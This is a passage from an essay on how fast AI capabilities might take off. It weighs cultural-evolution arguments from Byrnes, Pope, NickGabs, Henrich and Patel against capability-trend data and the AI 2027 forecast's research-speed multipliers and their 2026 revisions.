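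The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope left out much of how culture progresses. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the good ones and build on them. Language models were already good at taking in and passing on ideas, but Byrnes judged that publicly available models had little ability to select ideas in a way that accumulates. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes refuted ideas from its textbooks. A language model could do this only within the text it was currently working on, or when its developers trained it further.

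Byrnes asks readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AI can do something similar when it has a perfect outside check on its work, such as a chess simulator or Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. But mathematicians built their subject without Lean. They could tell whether an idea was plausible and fitted with what they already knew. People use the same kind of judgement in law, economics and business.

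Pope expected AIs to have difficulty mastering a new field without gathering data from it. Byrnes answered that judgement determines how much anyone gets out of data. Some scientists make far more progress per measurement than their colleagues, and sometimes the necessary data are already in published papers but nobody has analysed them well. An AI that acquired good judgement might therefore improve very quickly even with a fixed stock of text. This is also a problem for NickGabs, whose fourth step treats the available data as a constraint on how suddenly AI can improve. But Byrnes still expected the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, and suggested it might take a couple of years.

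The argument also leaves out sharing between AIs. NickGabs's third step covers what AIs learn from humans, but not what they might pass on to one another. *How Smart Are Humans?* supposes that humans are perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their advantage to language, a one-off gain that AI may not be able to repeat. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that if humans became powerful by passing on knowledge, AIs should gain even more from it, because copying a trained model loses nothing, while a brilliant teacher rarely brings a student up to the same level. In the formula Ngo used for how long a skill lasts, exact copying makes *p* equal to 1, and the skill never dies out.

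### Has progress been steady?

NickGabs argued that AI would not gain cultural ability suddenly, because language models were improving steadily. Four more years of data are now available. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as two straight lines.

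The best score has continued to rise. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025. ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Globaia, which charts the index, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. That is 20 points in a year, about 5 more than the earlier trend would have added, which equals four months of progress at the earlier rate. By comparison, the jump that AI Impacts found in computer chess equaled more than five years of progress.

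Most of the past year's gain came after June, when scores rose at roughly twice the trend rate, so a further acceleration may have begun. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. The original GPT-4, for example, has 125.8 points in the 2025 data and 122 in Globaia's chart. But an error of a few points couldn't hide a jump as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans.

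Particular abilities can improve steeply while the index rises steadily. The index rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task can be, in the time it would take a human, for a model to succeed half the time. Over the same 17 months, that length rose from 19 minutes to nearly five hours, although the later figure could plausibly be anywhere between two and twenty hours.

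Scores on a single test can rise even faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 scored higher still. This resembles the objection to Ngo about fishing and house-building, in which individual skills cross their thresholds abruptly while the total rises gradually.

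These scores don't quite measure what NickGabs meant by intelligence, which was the power to affect the actual world. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Progress in usefulness could therefore be less smooth than progress in scores, either lagging behind it or jumping ahead.

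### Is the stock of culture still fixed?

A commenter on NickGabs's post had already questioned whether the stock was fixed. The commenter wrote that language and abstract thought had existed for perhaps 100,000 years before human power exploded about 10,000 years ago, and that agriculture set off the explosion by allowing denser populations. The commenter granted that NickGabs might be right about the limits of networks that learn only from books, Wikipedia and blog posts, but argued that developers can supply many other kinds of data, any of which could do for AI what agriculture did for humans.

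A comment on Pope's post raised a similar difficulty. Culture may explain why humans overtook other hominins, but farming societies later overtook other human societies that also had culture. Henrich's idea of the collective brain may explain this second jump, since farming put more people in contact with one another. But AI could still have more than one such jump, because developers can increase the number of AIs, and the contact between them, far faster than any human population could grow.

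Reinforcement learning is the best candidate so far for a source of a new kind of data. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model learns from its own attempts, which no human wrote. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which rely heavily on this kind of training, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

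Epoch AI found the speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth allows models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the change, because developers also began using more computing power per answer in the same few months. But it does make the fourth step hard to accept as NickGabs wrote it. Even if the supply of human text stays roughly constant, the supply of useful training data has grown wherever a program can check the results. The effect so far is much smaller than agriculture's. Still, the one-off jump is the closest thing in the record to the exception NickGabs allowed, since reasoning models may have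 improved partly by learning to make better use of knowledge that earlier models already had.

NickGabs also expected the stock of knowledge to stop being constant once AIs contributed significantly to it. AIs now contribute significantly to mathematics. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos had each solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Byrnes replied to Pope, AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, as far as he knew.

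Some results are outside pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in black hole physics. It also lists a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. Since the theorem was already known, the formal proof is more a checkable text than a discovery.

But NickGabs's condition was about knowledge of the world, and most of these results required no experiments. Pope expected AIs to need fresh data to master new fields, which still seems reasonable for subjects such as biology. The fourth step no longer holds in mathematics, but it may hold longer in fields where progress depends on laboratory work.

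Its failure doesn't make the chimp analogy sound. Human culture began with almost nothing, so early additions could multiply it many times over. AIs are adding to a stock that already holds much of what humans have written down. Doubling that stock would take as much new knowledge as all previous generations produced.

The failure limits what NickGabs's argument can show about takeoff itself. Takeoff starts from roughly human-level ability, which is also about when one would expect AIs to begin contributing heavily to knowledge. A constant stock of culture was a reason to expect smooth progress up to that point, but not beyond it. Pope thought two kinds of feedback could still produce a fast takeoff: AIs doing AI research, and AIs seeking out their own training data. He expected neither to bring as large a relative jump as culture brought to humans, because neither would suddenly introduce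 a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

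## Daniel Kokotajlo's takeoff forecasts and the objection from cultural evolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, bases his forecasts on AIs doing AI research, one of the two kinds of feedback that Pope thought could still produce a fast takeoff. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

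### How the AI 2027 forecast works

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind the scenario. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. For each later milestone, they estimate how long humans alone would take to reach it. They then shorten that time using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve when AIs help with the research than when humans work alone.

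| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median time to next milestone, humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research far better than any human | 250 | 95 years |
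| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task far better than any human | 2,000 | |

During the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the multiplier grows exponentially from 5 to 25, so it averages (25 − 5)/ln 5, or about 12.4. If humans alone would need four years for this step, it would take 4/12.4 = 0.32 years with the multiplier, a little under four months. The median in the published simulation is 0.3 years. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years, which the forecast compresses into about one.

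The multipliers are much lower than the speed of the AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but set its multiplier at only 5, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide which to run.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they start with workers who think 30 times faster. These workers have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own time, and informal polls of researchers suggested that this would cut their progress to about 22%, leaving a multiplier of about 7. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, or a multiplier of nearly 8, which makes little difference.) They multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halve the result because copies share blind spots, which gives 26. An adjusted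 survey of five AI company employees gave 24.

Another method, which multiplied a list of separate speed-ups, gave 417. They rejected that figure as too high, even though they had used much the same method to get the 5 for the superhuman coder. They acknowledge this as a weakness.

The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns, so that equal gains in ability require multiplying all past research by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and 5 more to match the best. Total research then grows by a factor of 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as exceeding the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the typical one, so research must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If matching the best researcher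 took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60. Their 80% interval is correspondingly wide, from 2.3 to 380 years.

Chimpanzees appear only once in these forecasts, when Kokotajlo and Lifland write in an aside that AIs will eventually make discoveries that humans never could, as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No estimate depends on this comparison, so NickGabs could be entirely right about the chimp analogy without changing any number in the forecast.

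The forecast depends far more on differences among humans. Eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters, estimated how much faster a company would progress if everyone there were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from better judgement about experiments, or "research taste". The superintelligent researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best employee, so the factor of 3.25 applies twice. This multiplies progress by about 10 and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

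Henrich's work raises the question of whether AIs could exceed the best researchers' taste just by thinking better. If those researchers learned much of their taste from colleagues and past projects, AIs may also need a lot of research experience.

### Would AIs have to invent their own institutions?

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander on the day they released AI 2027. He pointed out that no human bureaucracy has been extremely efficient from the start. People on the savanna 200,000 years ago already had advantages over other animals, but joint-stock companies and capable states took a long time to evolve. Patel asked why a huge group of AIs doing research wouldn't also need a long period of population growth and social experimentation before they could work together well.

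Patel's argument is nearly the reverse of NickGabs's. NickGabs expected smooth progress because AI starts with human culture, whereas Patel expected slow progress because AIs would lack a culture suited to them.

Alexander answered that AI would have equivalents of both genetic and cultural evolution. The genetic equivalent would be training, since companies would train AIs to cooperate, and AIs with the same goals could cooperate as closely as ants do. For the cultural equivalent, there would be hundreds of thousands of AIs, and faster research would produce decades of progress in a year. The AIs would also have read management books, and developers could train teams of them in virtual environments.

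Kokotajlo answered that an AI running at 50 times human speed lives through a subjective year in about a week. An AI institution could therefore form, decay and collapse several times within 2027, and developers could train later AIs on the results. He added that AIs could begin with human arrangements, such as a hierarchy with defined roles and a shared Slack workspace.

Patel said he worried less about whether the AIs would share goals than about whether anyone would know how to run such an organisation. Kokotajlo called this "totally reasonable" and asked how long learning this would take. Patel suggested five years. Kokotajlo replied that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 subjective years, more than enough to sort out such problems. But the scenario allows only six to eight months, which is 25 to 33 subjective years. Kokotajlo accepted that either 18 months or two months was possible.

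Subjective time helps only with problems that AIs can solve by thinking and talking. A subjective year at that speed still includes only a week of computing for experiments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland account for in their own calculation. Agents could quickly notice that two teams were duplicating each other's work. But if the only test of an AI institution is how much good research it produces, 250 subjective years would provide only five calendar years of results. Patel's five years would also greatly change a forecast in which the whole takeoff lasts about one year.

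Kokotajlo thought he and his critics disagreed about whether the multiplier in AI 2027 would rise so fast, not about whether it would rise continuously. He said that people confuse slow progress with continuous progress, and that the multiplier rises steadily, without leaping from 5 to 25. The scenario is therefore a fast but continuous takeoff. It would probably count as fast by Christiano's definition too, since a one-year takeoff leaves no time for a four-year doubling of world output unless growth has already sped up. Alexander defended the scenario as plausible but gave only about a 20% chance that things would go that fast.

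### The starving explorers and learning by doing

Later in the interview, Patel brought up Henrich's stranded explorers, who starved because their intelligence could not replace local knowledge. Alexander gave almost all of the reply. Kokotajlo answered only "Let's hope!" when Patel said the evidence had made him wonder whether superintelligence was "fake".

Alexander said that Europeans had failed to survive in the Australian wilderness but had built an industrial civilisation, partly by collecting and combining cultural knowledge. He expected a superintelligence to learn from fewer examples than humans need, think faster, and divide the learning among many copies. He thought it would at first do much worse in the wild than an Aboriginal Australian with 50,000 years of inherited experiments, but could catch up quickly. Similarly, he argued, a team of ethnobotanists with modern technology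 could find out which Australian plants are safe to eat in far less than 50,000 years.

The example of the ethnobotanists is good evidence against the claim that only slow trial and error can produce such knowledge. It is weaker evidence for the power of raw intelligence, because ethnobotanists use methods that came from accumulated culture. But AIs would have those methods too, so the example still supports Alexander's conclusion that AIs could catch up quickly.

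Earlier in the interview, Kokotajlo had agreed with Patel that superintelligences would have to build and test things in laboratories and factories. But he argued that learning by doing is a skill that some people have more of than others, and that a superintelligence would need to do less to learn the same amount. He also expected there to be about a million superintelligences, thinking 50 to 100 times faster than people.

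They tried to put numbers on this by imagining modern visitors to ancient Rome who understood the general course of the Industrial Revolution but couldn't build the machines. The Industrial Revolution actually came roughly 2,000 years later. Kokotajlo asked whether the visitors could bring it about in 200 years, a tenfold speed-up, or in 20, a hundredfold one, and said he didn't know. Patel thought knowing how history had gone would help more than superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could have worked out much of that history in advance, including that steam-powered machines were possible.

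Their estimates differed by about a factor of ten. Kokotajlo asked how long an army of superintelligences with full government support in early 2028 would need to build a robot economy that could keep going without humans. Patel guessed it would take until around 2040, while AI 2027 has it taking about a year. Both accepted that superintelligence would eventually build such an economy, so Patel's objection, at least in this exchange, was to the pace.

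### Could AIs repeat the human jump?

A month earlier, in March 2025, Patel had put the opposite argument to Henrich, also drawing on cultural evolution. He said that AIs can copy their knowledge exactly, might exchange information directly, without words, and could grow in number almost without limit. He suggested that if Henrich is right about collective brains, AIs could make a jump in cultural learning as large as the one between other primates and humans. For example, nobody can reproduce the working culture of a company like SpaceX elsewhere, or even preserve it as employees leave, but Patel argued that a company of AIs could be copied a thousand times and set to work on a thousand problems.

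Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain" but had several reservations. He said that many innovations began as copying errors, which perfect copying would eliminate. He also thought chance meetings mattered, and pointed to a study in which Silicon Valley companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. He worried that AIs would run out of training data, and that a uniform population would lack the shocks, such as wars, pandemics and bad weather, that bring new information into human societies. A company culture copied exactly might no longer work ten years later, when everything around it had changed. He suggested keeping many different variants as a remedy. He said he had no strong opinions on the general question.

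His worry about errors has a partial answer. When people copy each other, the same imperfect process both preserves knowledge and changes it, so a society can preserve more knowledge only by changing it less. AI developers can store an exact copy of whatever works and vary other copies as much as they like. Patel remarked that the false statements language models sometimes invent might be a source of useful novelty. But variation helps only if someone or something can pick out the good variants, and Byrnes thought language models were poor at this.

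AI 2027 gets very little of its speed from the kind of jump Patel described. Because the extra workers are alike, Kokotajlo and Lifland discount their contribution so heavily that having 30 times as many speeds up progress by only about 50%. If Patel was right about AI cultural learning, the forecast could be too slow. In the April interview, Patel made the related point that AIs with general intelligence would also have memorised nearly all human knowledge. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that the scenario did not take much account of this and so might underestimate the rate of progress.

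### How the forecasts have changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier calculations. With Lifland's median estimates, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later, to the end of 2031. The main reason was that, in the new model, AI contributes much less to research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and an error in its code exaggerated the early speed-ups.

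The new model also had a slower median takeoff. In the old one, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The new model estimated how fast AIs acquire research taste from how quickly they had moved through the human range on other measures. In its median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste were improving. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first one, while at 1.2 they take 26 times as long. Growing compute makes the difference smaller in practice, and the model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

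Kokotajlo trusted the new model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates, and shifted some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He also suspected that takeoff could be extremely fast if it started later, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. Ngo had made a similar point about researchers who overlook an important idea while their hardware improves.

The 2026 revisions have mostly moved the dates earlier again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than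 stop using AI for their work.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried a simpler method that August. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date in the spring of 2028. The AI Futures Project also began to account for the training runs that companies need before they can use better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

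The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. METR also estimates that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the probability of one before 2029 at 50%.

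METR's estimate covers all progress, including that from additional computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the multipliers in AI 2027. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that algorithms normally provide half of all progress. If that is right and AI speeds up only that half, algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI, which is about half the multiplier of a superhuman coder.

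The companies' own reports are harder to convert into a research speed-up. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development the previous month, up from less than 1% in February. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that calculations like this set an upper limit, because an AI that chose better experiments would make the remaining work more productive.

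Google DeepMind reported in October that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which could speed up progress a little or a lot. The AI 2027 model also implies that a lab can automate most of its coding and still be limited by experiments and by the judgement of the people who choose them, so the October finding alone is not evidence against the model.
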